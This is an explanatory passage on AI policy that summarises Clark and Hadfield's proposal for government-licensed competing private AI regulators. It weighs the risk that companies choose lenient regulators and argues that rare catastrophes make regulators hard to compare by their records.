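In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose combining a mandate with competition. The government would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to achieve the results, and the government could withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to achieve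 them.

This differs from self-regulation because elected governments choose the goals. It could also attract money and technical talent that public agencies struggle to get. Two of the bills before Congress include independent verification organizations based on a similar idea.

As with auditors, companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield discuss two related failures. Credit rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose products they rated, gave high grades to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. American aviation authorities relied on Boeing to do much of the safety work on its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Clark and Hadfield find more encouraging examples in private certifiers of medical devices and Britain's approved regulators of lawyers, and argue that close government oversight can limit the danger.

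Such oversight is easiest when failures are common enough to count. Clark and Hadfield illustrate their plan with commercial drones, where a government could compare the accident rates of different regulators' clients within a few years. Catastrophes are too rare for that comparison. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one each year and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90 percent chance. The government would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests and by whether they ever stopped a release, which would require many of the experts it had hoped the market would supply.
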